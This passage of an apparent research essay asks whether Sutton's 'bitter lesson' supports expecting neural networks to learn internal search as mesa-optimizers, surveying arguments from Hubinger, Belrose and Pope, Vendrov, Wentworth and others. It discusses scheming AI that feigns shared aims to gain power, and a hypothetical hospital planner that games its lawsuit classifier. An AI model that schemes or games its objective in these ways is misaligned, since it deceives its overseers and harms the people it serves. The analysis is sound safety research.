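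Search may also have won partly because people had to write the programs. The same post points out that a programmer's time usually costs much more than a computer's, so programmers favor short programs that are easy to write and check. With no limit on computation, the shortest exact solution is often some form of search. An extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is very simple to write but far too slow to be practical. Gradient descent doesn't require anyone to write out each rule, so a network with enough room may easily learn ten thousand special cases that would be too laborious to program by hand.

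Byrnes's account of which jobs suit automated design raises a similar doubt. Byrnes thinks it works best for algorithms that need little computation to run and are far too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on simple principles and can run for weeks on a supercomputer. Byrnes does not apply this test to learned search, but tree search looks more like a learning algorithm than an image classifier, because a page of code can describe it and it can use as much computation as is available.

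Because of these differences, a defender cannot get the bridge premise from Sutton by treating gradient descent as a very fast research community. The premise could still be true, since training might favor search for other reasons, as it may in randomized mazes.

### Weak evidence is still evidence

An invalid argument can still provide some evidence for its conclusion. Smoke is evidence of a fire, for example, though it doesn't prove there is one. Likewise, the bitter lesson could give us slightly more reason to expect learned search without implying it.

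Take some invented numbers. Before hearing of the bitter lesson, someone puts the probability that a certain kind of network will learn an internal search at 0.30. This person thinks the lesson would have a 0.9 chance of holding in a world where such networks learn to search, and a 0.8 chance in a world where they don't. The lesson is likely in both because most of Sutton's history would have gone the same way. Deep Blue would still have beaten Kasparov with a search that engineers wrote, and learned features would still have beaten hand-designed ones in vision. By Bayes' rule, the probability of internal search after learning that the lesson holds is

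(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33

The lesson has raised the probability that networks search internally by about three percentage points. To raise it to one half, the lesson would have to be about 2.3 times as likely if networks search internally as if they don't. If the lesson's probability is 0.9 with internal search, it would have to be about 0.39 without it. The defender would then need to explain why search and learning would probably have lost to hand-written knowledge if networks did not search internally, and nothing in Sutton's history suggests that they would have.

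Readers also risk counting the lesson twice. Most people with an opinion about mesa-optimizers already know that search did well in chess and Go, and their starting estimate probably reflects it. Reading the same history in Sutton's essay is not a reason to raise that estimate again.

The defender's best reply is that the same features of a task may explain both which methods work for designers and what networks learn. Search helps a chess program because the value of a move depends on the opponent's answer, the reply to that answer, and so on. This is true whether a programmer or gradient descent produces the player. The success of built-in search could therefore be evidence that the task rewards looking ahead, which may lead training to produce learned search as well. This argument doesn't require the lesson itself to apply to weights.

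This makes the evidence stronger for some tasks and weaker for others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all hard tasks reward looking ahead. Built-in search comes to dominate 90 percent of those tasks and 30 percent of the rest. Networks learn internal search on 50 percent of the tasks that reward looking ahead and on 10 percent of the others. Before we know whether built-in search came to dominate a particular task, the probability that networks learn search on it is 0.30, as before. That probability rises to 0.40 if built-in search came to dominate and falls to 0.15 if it did not.

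On these assumptions, someone who uses the common-cause reply should expect learned search more in chess and Go than in vision and speech, where Sutton credits learning. Because the history is divided in this way, it gives little support to a general expectation that all sufficiently capable networks will search.

The reply also depends on what it means for a task to reward search. AlphaZero's rating fell by almost 700 points without its tree search, which shows that looking ahead is very valuable in chess when the program can run its network hundreds of extra times. A learned search has to fit within a single forward pass, where it takes up capacity the network could use for something else. The common cause is strong only if looking ahead is still worthwhile under that constraint. That could well be true of a short search through two or three promising moves, even if a search on Deep Blue's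 scale would never fit.

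## The view that the essay counts against tidy internal search

One could also draw the opposite conclusion from Sutton's essay. In the last paragraph he turns from methods to minds, and describes their contents as "tremendously, irredeemably complex". A mesa-optimizer, with its objective and its search, is a fairly simple picture of a mind. If minds are as complex as Sutton thinks, trained networks may not fit that picture.

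### Two readings of the last paragraph

Sutton tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds, such as space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. He writes that these all belong to an outside world of endless complexity, and that designers should build in only "meta-methods" that can find and capture that complexity. He wants agents that "can discover like we can", and he thinks that building in what people have already discovered makes it harder to see how discovery works.

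On one reading, "contents" covers everything in a mind, including how it makes decisions. A network that has learned chess or English would then hold a tangled mix of specialized facts about the world and habits of action. Expecting to find a clean search procedure with a separate objective would repeat the old chess researchers' mistake of assuming that a mind is organized in the way people find easiest to describe.

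On the other reading, only knowledge of the world is complex, and the process that acquires and uses it can be simple. Sutton wants agents that discover things, and discovery usually involves trying out possibilities, so this reading seems to favor networks that learn to search.

The unqualified word "contents" supports the first reading, but Sutton's examples count against it. Space, objects, agents and symmetries are all things that a mind thinks about, and the list doesn't include planning, choosing or wanting. Sutton also recommends two simple procedures, search and learning, so he can't believe that everything in a capable agent must be complicated. AlphaZero's tree search, for example, is short enough to describe in a paragraph, but it relies on a network full of chess knowledge that nobody could write down.

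Of the four examples, "multiple agents" best supports the first reading. A trained network may itself be an agent, and a simple way to think about an agent is that it has a goal and searches for ways to reach it. In the MIT lecture covered by The Tech, Sutton said that truly modeling other agents is intractable because their minds are as complex as one's own. But a mind too complex to model in full can still contain a search, as people's minds do when they plan several moves ahead at chess.

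The second reading is right about the source of the complexity, but it puts the discoverer at the wrong level. Sutton is telling designers what to aim for, and he wants them to build the meta-methods. At MIT he imagined a core architecture of perhaps five pages of code that would contain nothing specific to the world and would gain knowledge as the agent ran. People would write this small discoverer, which would then learn an enormous amount of content.

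In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton described a design in which the system also learns a small part of its own method of discovery. Each weight would have its own learning rate, which the system would learn along with everything else. People would still write the rule for learning these rates.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, come closest to the second reading. They think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for a machine's reasoning, and that a system could in principle find a better one by "learning how to think from experience". This is a claim about the inner level, and a network that learned how to think might well learn to search. But they do not say it would, and they wrote this six years after the essay.

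Another of Sutton's later ideas gives some support to the first reading. He told Sequoia Capital that because the world is so much more complex than any agent, the agent's approximations will be severe, and the agent needs ones tuned to the part of the world it is in. A mind made of local approximations seems more like a collection of specialized habits than a universal planner. Sutton doesn't draw that conclusion, though, and in the same conversation he insisted that an agent has to be able to plan.

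### Why separable goals may be expensive

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defend a view of networks much like the one in the first reading. They never mention Sutton or the bitter lesson, so the link between their view and his last paragraph is not theirs.

Their subject is scheming, in which an AI pretends to share people's aims while it plans to gain power. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had discussed a "counting argument" for expecting it: a very wide range of goals would lead a schemer to behave well in training, whereas a model that is not scheming needs rather specific goals to do so, and training is therefore more likely to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalize. In one of their examples, a network learns four-digit addition from 992 problems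 out of 100 million. There are 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer the remaining problems is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all functions that fit the examples are wrong on nearly every other input, yet real networks do learn to add. Training evidently does not select among these functions at random.

Belrose and Pope then argue against the idea that an AI has a "goal slot" separate from a "goal-achieving engine", so that the engine would smoothly pursue any new goal put in the slot. They expect a network to learn many heuristics, each triggered by a particular context. Pursuit of a goal may be a convenient summary of the resulting behavior, but in their view the behavior comes first. Belrose later explained that this part of the essay is a fallback for readers who still accept some version of the counting argument. Belrose also said that they had not meant to deny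 that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

They quote Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) on the computation that a goal slot requires. Millidge starts from a system with three separate parts. A world model predicts the outcome of each plan, a reward model ranks the outcomes, and a planner picks the plan with the best one. Engineers could replace any part and keep the other two. Many reinforcement learning systems lack this division because their weights learn to output good actions directly. This avoids the computation of planning afresh at every step, but a policy learned for one reward may be terrible for another.

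Millidge argues that full separation is inefficient for three related reasons. The system has to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case another goal needs it. It can't exploit the peculiarities of the problem it faces, and it can't store ready-made responses to recurring situations. A network trained for one purpose would do better to use its capacity for that purpose.

Belrose and Pope end their quotation just before Millidge describes full separation as one end of a curve. Systems fall at different points on the curve, with both humans and powerful deep learning systems somewhere between the ends. How separated a network becomes depends on how much flexibility its work requires. A chess network has the same goal in every game and gains little from being able to change it. For an assistant that gets a new task from every user, flexibility is much more likely to be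 worth its drawbacks.

The cost argument is also aimed at searches whose objective can be swapped for another, which are only one kind of learned search. A mesa-optimizer has to represent its objective explicitly, but that objective need not be replaceable. A chess network could compare a few moves by a criterion too entangled with its knowledge of chess to be used for anything else, and it would still be searching. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* comes closer to denying that networks learn to search at all, since it suggests that training under a fixed budget may produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics". But a commenter on the post expected networks to learn heuristics that make a search more efficient, and the post's author agreed that being "search-like" is a matter of degree.

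Millidge's argument about compute also doesn't fit naturally with the bitter lesson. Someone applying Sutton's history inside networks could reply that specialization helps in the short term but flexibility wins in the long term. The limited compute available in a forward pass makes that reply doubtful, but it is at least as faithful to Sutton as the claim that he predicts tangled internals.

### The hospital that stops operating

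Belrose and Pope also argue that a system could search using an internal objective without coherently pursuing that objective. They imagine a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate *N* plans for an operation. A classifier trained on past cases estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

The classifier makes no difference when *N* is 1, even though it would be natural to say that this system wants to avoid lawsuits. The hospital then gets whatever plan the language model proposes first. When *N* is 10, it gets the safest-looking of ten ordinary plans, and most of what is good or bad about that plan still comes from the language model. Belrose and Pope compare the classifier's role to an update on the model's prior expectations about what a plan looks like.

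With a very large *N*, the system starts to find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes. Their example is a plan in which the staff clean the operating room constantly and never perform the surgery. Suppose, with an invented number, that one proposal in 10,000 is of this kind and that it always gets a lower score than a real operation. The probability that the system chooses such a plan is

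1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*N*

This is about 0.1 percent for ten proposals, 63 percent for 10,000, and more than 99.99 percent for 100,000. More search has made the system worse at planning operations.

Belrose and Pope stress that this search does not make the system a schemer. A plan to blackmail the administrator into canceling all future surgery might prevent lawsuits, but the classifier has no reason to give it an extreme score. The classifier learned which features distinguish safe plans from risky ones in the hospital's records, and replacing the blackmail with another mention of cleaning or checking would lower the score further. Belrose and Pope concede that a real learned search would not consist of one round of random proposals. But they think any such search would use scores from some internal classifier to select among internal computations, and they see no reason to expect the highest-scoring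 options to be competent plans for taking over anything.

The example works because the classifier scores descriptions of plans and never predicts what would happen to the patient. In chess, the rules determine which positions can follow a move, and the game ends in a definite result, so more search usually brings AlphaZero closer to winning. Whether a learned search pursues its objective coherently depends on which of these cases it resembles, and in particular on whether its scores still track real outcomes when it searches for extreme scores. Training would tend to correct mistakes in the criterion that reduce reward, but only if they come up during training.

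Incoherent pursuit can also do a lot of harm, in this case to the hospital's patients. The hospital system is also tidy. It has a generator, a scoring rule and a selection step, and it has a goal slot, since an engineer could replace the lawsuit classifier with one that estimates cost. The example therefore doesn't support the idea that learned contents will be a tangle. It is an objection only to what people usually infer from tidy search.

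### Wentworth's reply

In the comments on the post, John Wentworth agreed that Belrose and Pope had refuted a common version of the counting argument, but thought a better version survived. In that version, general-purpose search would appear in networks for the same reasons that networks generalize. Far more settings of the weights produce simple behavior than any particular complicated behavior, which may be why a network that has seen 992 sums learns to add. If a general search is a compact way to do well on many problems, the same bias toward simplicity could lead training to it.

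Wentworth also objected to inferring a network's structure from how it was trained. Belrose and Pope had pointed out that training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from separately trained modules. Wentworth answered that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, and they turned out very modular. A network trained as a whole can likewise develop modules. The same gap between training method and resulting structure undermines the direct inference from Sutton to mesa-optimizers.

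One of the post's authors asked for a rigorous definition of search and for a reason to think it would be compact in the relevant sense. Wentworth granted that search and the biases of neural networks are not understood well enough for a formal argument, and was "pretty skeptical" that internal general-purpose search is compact in the architectures of the time. Wentworth also thought that the overall point about goals was probably mostly true of language models, though false of humans. So in 2024 the two sides agreed more about existing networks than about what later architectures might learn. They disagreed about which inner algorithms training favors, which is the subject of the bridge premise, and neither side appealed to Sutton to settle it.

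### The objection applies in both directions

If the objection is right and Sutton's lesson is only about the methods people design, it supports neither the prediction that networks will learn to search nor the prediction that they won't. A critic can't dismiss the first inference as a confusion of designers' methods with what networks learn, and then cite the essay as evidence that learned minds are too messy for search. Belrose and Pope don't make this mistake, since they argue from the drawbacks of flexibility and the behavior of trained classifiers. But a reader would make it by adding Sutton's last paragraph to their case.

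A defender of the first reading can reply that the last paragraph is an exception, because Sutton does describe minds there. That is partly right. If the contents of minds in general are irredeemably complex, then so are the contents of a capable network. This is a claim about what networks learn, and it implies that a capable network holds a vast amount of knowledge that resists any short summary. But a network would need such knowledge whether it searches, and has to judge candidates, or relies on heuristics, and has to choose well without comparing them. Finding that a network's contents are complex would therefore be almost no evidence of which kind of network it is.

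The paragraph does bear on how simple a mesa-objective could be. In most tasks, an objective has to refer to something in the outside world. The maze agent's goal, "reach something red", is easy to state in English, but inside a network it would depend on what the network had learned about colors, lighting and the edges of objects. The hospital's criterion is just as easy to name, but it consists of thousands of statistical associations in old records. If Sutton is right about the world, researchers who find a search inside a network should expect the search procedure to be much easier to describe than the standard it uses to choose.

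## Arguments for internal search that do not rest on the essay

The main case for mesa-optimizers does not depend on Sutton's essay, so it stands even if the inference from Sutton is rejected. Hubinger and colleagues published their paper in June 2019, a few months after *The Bitter Lesson*, and none of the paper's 35 references is to Sutton. They discuss chess and Go, where Sutton says search won, but they use the games to ask what kind of task search helps with, and then what kind of training process would find a search algorithm.

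### Why search might generalize better

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. Picking one option out of eight takes three bits, because the set of options has to be halved three times. They assume that good performance in a given environment requires some minimum number of bits. Training can supply those bits by selecting weights that encode well-tuned responses, or the trained network can supply them while it runs by selecting among possible actions.

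Many models of the time used far more computation in training than in running. The paper suggests that such models generally do better to rely on heuristics tuned during training than to search. But search may be better suited to highly varied tasks, because it only has to find a good action for the current situation, while a heuristic has to work in every situation the network meets. A network that searches can also adjust to an unfamiliar situation immediately, without more training.

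They sketch this with a toy model. An environment has *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training has *P* bits to spend. Producing a network that can do *x* bits of optimization whenever it runs costs *f*(*x*) of those bits, and training spreads the rest evenly over the situations. The best *x* is the one that maximizes

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

The paper gives no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate its formula. Suppose *P* is a million bits and each bit of search uses up 1,000 bits of training. With 100 situations, a network that never searches gets 10,000 bits per situation, and one that does 20 bits of search gets 9,820. With 100,000 situations, the totals per situation are 10 bits without search and 29.8 with it. At this rate, search gives more bits per situation once there are more than 1,000 situations.

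The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs its own policy. Chess has an astronomical number of positions, but a lesson about trapped bishops applies to many of them, so the relevant *N* is much smaller than the number of positions. A footnote mentions that limited computation caps *x*, but below that cap, the model lets a network search without giving up anything else it could have computed. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that the model makes many questionable simplifications.

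They also think that a network could be more likely to learn search if its task involves people. People often plan, so a network that predicts what they will do or write may have to represent planning, and it could then use the same mechanism for its own choices. But if engineers supply a tree search, as AlphaZero's did, the network has less to gain from learning one. An engineer who follows Sutton's advice by writing a search may therefore make learned search less likely, which is nearly the opposite of the direct inference's conclusion.

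### Search as a compressed policy

According to the compression argument, training may produce internal search when a task requires complicated behavior, because training tends to favor simpler algorithms and a search procedure can be a short description of a very complicated policy. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network trained on a single long maze. A list of every turn would be long, but a general procedure for finding a path through any maze is fairly short. If the pressure toward short descriptions is strong enough, training might produce a network that can solve all mazes, even though it has seen only one. Compression does not help when there is no pattern to exploit, as when a classifier learns random labels.

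The pressure toward simplicity could come from an explicit penalty on the weights, from the network's limited size, or from the architecture, since networks tend to fit simple functions to data even without a penalty. According to the paper, a system that learns a separate answer for each input will never be a mesa-optimizer, while a training process that looked for the shortest source code plausibly would produce one, but it is less clear whether realistic training methods would.

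Hubinger and colleagues also anticipate the main objection to the compression argument, which is that a penalty on running time should favor heuristics worked out in advance during training, because a search takes time to run. They offer a speculative conjecture that the smallest logic circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. Whether compression favors search therefore depends on whether training favors short programs or programs that need little computation.

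### Vendrov's objection and Wentworth's answer

Ivan Vendrov argued in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that training has no strong preference for short programs. Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how long a program takes to run, but gradient descent has to work within a fixed budget. In Vendrov's example, that budget includes 50 sequential steps and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Replacing a policy with a search for that policy shortens the description, but gradient descent favors shorter descriptions little or not at all, and the search uses up part of the budget.

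Vendrov grants several exceptions. The argument is only about search, so a network could still learn to control something by comparing its present state with a desired one and acting to close the gap. In randomized mazes, where heuristics offer no easy shortcut, even a weak preference for simplicity could tip a network toward search. Future training methods might also have to send what the network learns through a low-bandwidth channel, for example if many computers trained one network over slow connections. That would restore the pressure toward short descriptions.

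Vendrov adds that short programs are not always easy to predict. One rule halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. The rule fits on one line, but starting from 27 it takes 111 steps to reach 1 and climbs to 9,232 on the way. A large collection of heuristics might behave more predictably than a compact search with a simple, brittle objective.

John Wentworth answered within days with two further arguments for learned search. The first is that many heuristics serve a wide range of goals. Straight-line distance, for example, is a useful guide for travel between almost any two places on a road map. The second is that a searcher can produce new heuristics in a general way, by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. Someone in a maze can imagine that the walls are gone, see which direction the exit is in, and first try the corridors that go roughly that way.

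Wentworth's other argument relies on recursion, since large problems often break into smaller ones of the same kind. A driver planning a long trip, for example, first works out how to reach a city along the way. A single procedure that accepts any start and any destination can plan every leg, so training for compactness should favor it. Training should therefore favor a search that can take different goals even in a network with a single fixed goal, which bears on Belrose and Pope's doubts about goal slots.

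The argument about heuristics weakens Vendrov's point about how much computation search needs, since a well-guided search can examine far fewer options. Recursion is more of a problem, because an ordinary network cannot call the same procedure again later in a forward pass. *Searching for Search* (2022) explains that a layer cannot pass information back to itself. If a search relies on an evaluation function, the network has to learn a separate copy of that function for each point in the sequence where it is used.

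*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished post about the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the same fact to answer the compression argument. A search takes little code in most programming languages because a loop can repeat the same instructions. A standard network must encode each round of the search in different weights, so the search is no longer compact. The post adds that gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its own effect on the loss, so it would be a big coincidence if training produced matching copies of the same step in many layers.

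That is probably too pessimistic. If each extra round of search improves the output a little, training could add the rounds one by one. Transformers also apply the same weights at every position in their input, so they can reuse a procedure many times in parallel, though not in sequence. And a model that writes a chain of thought does have a loop, because it runs all its layers again for each new piece of text.

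### Finding a route

Suppose a network receives a starting place and a destination on a fixed road map and has to output the first move of a shortest route. It could store every answer and find each move with a single lookup, but it would need 100 × 99 = 9,900 answers for 100 places, one for each ordered pair, and 999,000 for 1,000 places.

Breadth-first search is a much shorter program. It marks the destination, then every place one road away, then every place two roads away, and so on until it reaches the start. The first move is to the neighbor from which the start was marked. The program takes a few lines, plus the map. If no place has more than four roads, the map takes at most 400 entries for 100 places and 4,000 for 1,000. The stored answers take up about 25 times as much room in the first case and 250 times as much in the second. But the search may visit every place on the map for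 each query.

A network that checked one place per step might not finish either search within 50 sequential steps. But a network can mark the neighbors of all the marked places at once, so the number of steps depends on the length of the route. If the 100 places form a 10-by-10 grid, no shortest route has more than 18 roads, so the search can finish within 50 steps. In a 25-by-40 grid of 1,000 places, the shortest route can have 63 roads, which is too many unless the network searches from both ends until the two searches meet.

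However, each layer needs its own copy of the map. In the small grid, a layer needs up to five connections for each place, four for its roads and one to keep it marked, or up to 500 in total. Eighteen layers need 9,000 connections, compared with 9,900 stored answers, so most of the saving disappears. In the large grid, two searches of 32 layers together need about 320,000 connections, roughly a third of the 999,000 stored answers. These counts are rough, because a stored answer would also take more than one connection and the search needs extra machinery to read off the first move. But they show that much of a search program's compactness comes from the loop.

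A trained network might well use neither method. On a complete grid, moving toward the destination always works, without a table or search. If a river with two bridges crosses the map, the network could add a rule to head for the nearer bridge and learn some exceptions. Vendrov expects this kind of bundle of heuristics.

The answer changes if the map is new each time. If just 20 roads may be open or closed, there are 1,048,576 possible maps, and storing the answers for all of them would take more than 10 billion entries even with only 100 places. Rules about one river's bridges are little use on a map with a different river. The network therefore has to work from the map in its input, and marking outward from the destination is a good way to do that. The number of sequential steps is still limited, so a network might learn to handle routes up to a certain length in one pass and need a chain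 of thought, or layers it can run repeatedly, for longer ones.

### What counts as search

Vendrov uses "search" narrowly, to mean comparing candidates, while Wentworth uses it broadly, to mean general problem solving. Three examples from Vendrov's post and its comments show where the two senses differ.

A* is a standard algorithm for finding routes. For each place it has reached, it adds the distance traveled so far to an estimate of the distance left, and it explores the place with the lowest total next. Vendrov and Wentworth both call this search, Vendrov because A* typically evaluates a huge number of candidates on realistic problems, and Wentworth because it is a general method that works on a wide variety of problems.

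A thermostat compares the temperature with a target and turns the heating on or off. Vendrov considers it a central example of something that does not search, even though it has a goal and represents it. Wentworth's definition would also exclude it, but on the grounds that it can solve only one narrow problem.

They differ over Gauss-Jordan elimination, a method for solving sets of linear equations by combining them until each unknown stands alone. Given x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, adding the equations gives 2x = 6, so x is 3 and y is 2. The method never tries out a pair of values to see whether it fits. Vendrov thinks it would be strange to call this a search, but points out that Wentworth's description seems to include it. Another commenter complains that the description also seems to cover lookup tables. Wentworth replies that the description leaves out methods that work on only a small number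 of problems.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer is closer to Vendrov's usage, since it requires the system to look through possible outputs for ones that score well. Elimination instead calculates the answer directly. Training could therefore give a network powerful general methods of this kind, and Wentworth's prediction would come true without producing a mesa-optimizer in the original sense. The difference may matter less for very capable systems. Vendrov remarks that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a worse action, which would make it the same as optimal control.

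The candidates may also be hard to recognize. *Searching for Search* points out that a chess player can look for threats, which any successful plan must deal with, instead of comparing whole plans. A network that did this would be searching, but researchers who looked inside it only for candidate moves might miss the search.

### The example of human evolution

Human evolution is the best-known case of an outer process that produced an inner searcher. Natural selection favors whatever reproduces well, but people also pursue aims of their own, as when they decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues call this an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. It proves that a process that selects only on results can produce a planner, but it is much harder to infer from one species how often such processes do so.

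Unlike gradient descent, evolution also cannot set the connections in a brain one at a time, because it selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly. This favors compact designs, and a general planner may be one. Hubinger and colleagues call this constraint an information funnel and acknowledge that deep learning has nothing like it, since training adjusts every weight directly. Biology also has easy access to loops. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* points out that a cell can use the same gene, and a brain the same neuron, countless times in a lifetime.

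One commenter on Vendrov's post thought this gave the genome too much importance. The commenter argued that search is so useful that humans would probably have been less successful without it. Vendrov replied that people owe their advantage over other species mainly to language and imitation, which let them accumulate knowledge. The commenter answered that both matter, and that inventing the printing press or the steam engine takes more than imitation. If the commenter is right, training could produce search because it is useful, even without a bottleneck, as long as the search fits the network's budget.

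Quintin Pope makes a different objection to the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when AI abilities leap ahead, as human abilities did. Pope observes that evolution makes one small adjustment per generation, while each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion, assuming two a second for 20 years. In most species, everything an animal's brain has learned is lost when it dies. Human culture passes some of it on, and even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers, by contrast, put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the result.

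Pope concludes that learning within a person's lifetime is a better analogy than evolution for training a network. This counts against predictions that a learned search will suddenly outpace the gradient descent that produced it. It is a weaker objection to the claim that networks can learn to search, because people also learn to plan during their lives. Chess beginners, for example, learn through practice to look several moves ahead, although evolution had already given them brains that are good at planning.

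### Simple functions, small circuits and short programs

The compression argument needs training to favor short programs, but there is better evidence that training favors simplicity in some looser sense. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a network trained from the same starting weights on 256 tiny tasks favored the simpler ones. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Mingard and colleagues set a network's weights at random, without any training, and found that the resulting functions tended to have short descriptions. But it objects that every method of prediction favors whatever is short in some description language. We can therefore infer little about search from a bias toward simplicity until we know which description language is relevant to networks.

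For one type of network, that language is close to an ordinary programming language. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies networks that run the same layers in a loop and store each weight with fixed precision. Engineers usually add a penalty that keeps weights small during training. Musat proves that the smallest total weight *W* that can compute a function, in suitable units, approaches

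*W* ≈ *K* / log₂ *K*

as *K* grows, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for that function. By this approximation, a function whose shortest program has a million bits needs about 50,000 nonzero weights of the smallest permitted size. The proof works in both directions. A list of the nonzero weights and their positions is a description of the network, so a network with few of them amounts to a short program. Conversely, the pattern of zero and nonzero weights can store a program for the rest of the network to run.

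Because these networks can loop for as long as they need to, a short search procedure counts as simple however long it runs. This result is the strongest theoretical support for the compression argument, and it could matter for language models, because Musat treats a chain of thought as another kind of looping. But the theorem is about the best possible weights, and Musat says it does not cover how training proceeds. Musat also found that choosing weights independently at random does not readily produce the same preference for short programs. As the networks grow, either those with small weights become vanishingly rare, or almost none of the networks ever output anything.

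Networks without loops seem to favor small circuits instead. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) studies ResNets, in which each layer adds its result to the previous layer's. Jacot relates a measure of the size of their weights to the size of the smallest logic circuit that approximates the same function. A circuit needs separate parts for each operation, so a long computation needs a large circuit even if a short program can describe it. Jacot notes that small circuits do worse than short programs on tasks where the program runs for much longer than its length would suggest. Breadth-first search on a large map is such a program.

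If Hubinger and colleagues were right that the smallest circuit is never a mesa-optimizer, and training found the smallest circuit, ordinary networks would not become mesa-optimizers. Jacot's result is much too loose to show that training finds the smallest circuit. Minimizing the weights guarantees only that the circuit will be no larger than about the square of the smallest possible size. In the small-grid example, the search needed 9,000 connections and the table 9,900 entries, so we could not use such a guarantee to predict which one a network would learn.

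*From SLT to AIT*, a 2025 post, compares networks with programs that have limited time and memory, which is a fairer comparison for Vendrov's purposes. It derives similar limits on prediction error for an idealized learner that starts from all possible weights and for one that starts from all such programs. Each learner does almost as well as any efficient predictor available to it, apart from a penalty for the number of bits needed to specify that predictor. The post leaves open whether the same predictors take few bits to specify in both settings. A proof turned out to be harder than expected even for transformers that use a chain of thought.

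Gradient descent may also fail to reach a solution that is simple by any of these measures. Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, discuss a task in which the correct output depends on whether an odd number of certain inputs are 1, and the learner has to work out which inputs count. Linear algebra solves this easily, using a version of the elimination method described above. A network struggles because there is usually no sign that a guess is nearly right. The three disagree about how much this matters, but Dmitry argues that a network can learn an algorithm only if a series of workable intermediate steps leads to it.

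Training sometimes replaces a table with a compact method. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It first memorized the training examples and did no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, it became almost perfect on examples it had never seen. Researchers who examined the weights found that it now represented numbers as positions on a circle and added them with trigonometry. The post does not claim that this proves a consistent bias toward simplicity. The network's last step scores all 113 possible answers, as any classifier scores its possible labels, but the trigonometry computes the sum. In this case compression led to a direct calculation, more like Gauss-Jordan elimination than A*.

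## Have automated searches replaced hand-written learning algorithms?

Clune and Cannell make different forms of the historical argument for learned search, that training will take over the design of learning algorithms just as it took over the design of edge detectors. Computers have since discovered several good learning algorithms, though people still write most of the program around them.

### A search for a loss function

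One of the papers Gwern raised with Byrnes in 2021 was *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* by Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021). Gwern asked why it wasn't a case of evolutionary search inventing temporal-difference (TD) learning, a central idea in reinforcement learning.

In the version of TD learning at issue, a network estimates the total reward *Q* that will follow from taking a given action in a given situation. After the action, the program knows the immediate reward *r* and the new situation, so it can calculate a better-informed target:

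*Y* = *r* + γ · (the highest *Q* available in the new situation)

Here γ slightly discounts later rewards. Training then reduces (*Q* − *Y*)², the squared gap between the estimate and the target. DQN, a hand-written algorithm famous for learning to play Atari games, uses this loss.

Co-Reyes and colleagues had a computer search for the loss. Each candidate was a graph of up to 20 operations, such as adding two numbers, taking a maximum or applying a neural network. The search scored each candidate by using it as the loss to train an agent from scratch. From a population of 300 candidates, it repeatedly drew 25 at random, added a copy of the best one with one operation changed, and discarded the oldest member of the population. About one time in twenty, it added a new random candidate instead of a changed copy. The search ran on 300 processors for about 72 hours and evaluated about 20,000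 candidates.

Starting from random graphs, and with two training tasks (balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft), the search arrived at exactly the TD loss. With pole-balancing alone, it found the same loss without the discount γ. Other searches started from DQN's loss and found new ones. The simplest, DQNReg, is

*L* = (*Q* − *Y*)² + 0.1*Q*

The extra term pushes estimates down. For a fixed target, the loss is lowest when *Q* is 0.05 below *Y*, which counteracts DQN's tendency to overestimate rewards. The search that found DQNReg used only three small grid-world tasks, but DQNReg also beat DQN's published scores on all four Atari games that Co-Reyes and colleagues list. In Road Runner, for example, it scored 65,516 points to DQN's 39,544.

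### What the 104 bits measure

Byrnes replied that the search had filled one gap in a program that people had written. Running the best algorithm requires probably many thousands of lines of human-written code to choose actions, store experience and carry out gradient descent. The search added only the loss, which by Byrnes's estimate contains at most 104 bits. The search could find TD learning because Co-Reyes and colleagues had designed its language to be able to express existing algorithms.

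The estimate measures how many alternatives the search had to choose from. A string of 104 bits can specify one loss out of about 2 × 10³¹, and it would fit into 13 characters of plain text. Byrnes wasn't sure of the calculation, and the figure may be too low. Choosing among the 26 available kinds of operation at each of 20 places already takes about 94 bits, which leaves only about 10 for choosing every operation's inputs. But Byrnes's argument would work just as well if the figure were a few hundred bits.

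A choice can be difficult and important even if it amounts to a small number of bits. The search could test only about one in 10²⁷ of those losses. A researcher who devised DQNReg by hand would have added just as little to the same thousands of lines of code.

Byrnes's point about legibility is stronger. Co-Reyes and colleagues could write the loss function their search found in one line and explain why it works, which nobody can do for an image classifier. Byrnes allowed that a few more such searches might even lead to AGI, but he doubted that any of them could supply enough information to build a learning algorithm its programmers would not recognize.

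### A learning rule made of weights

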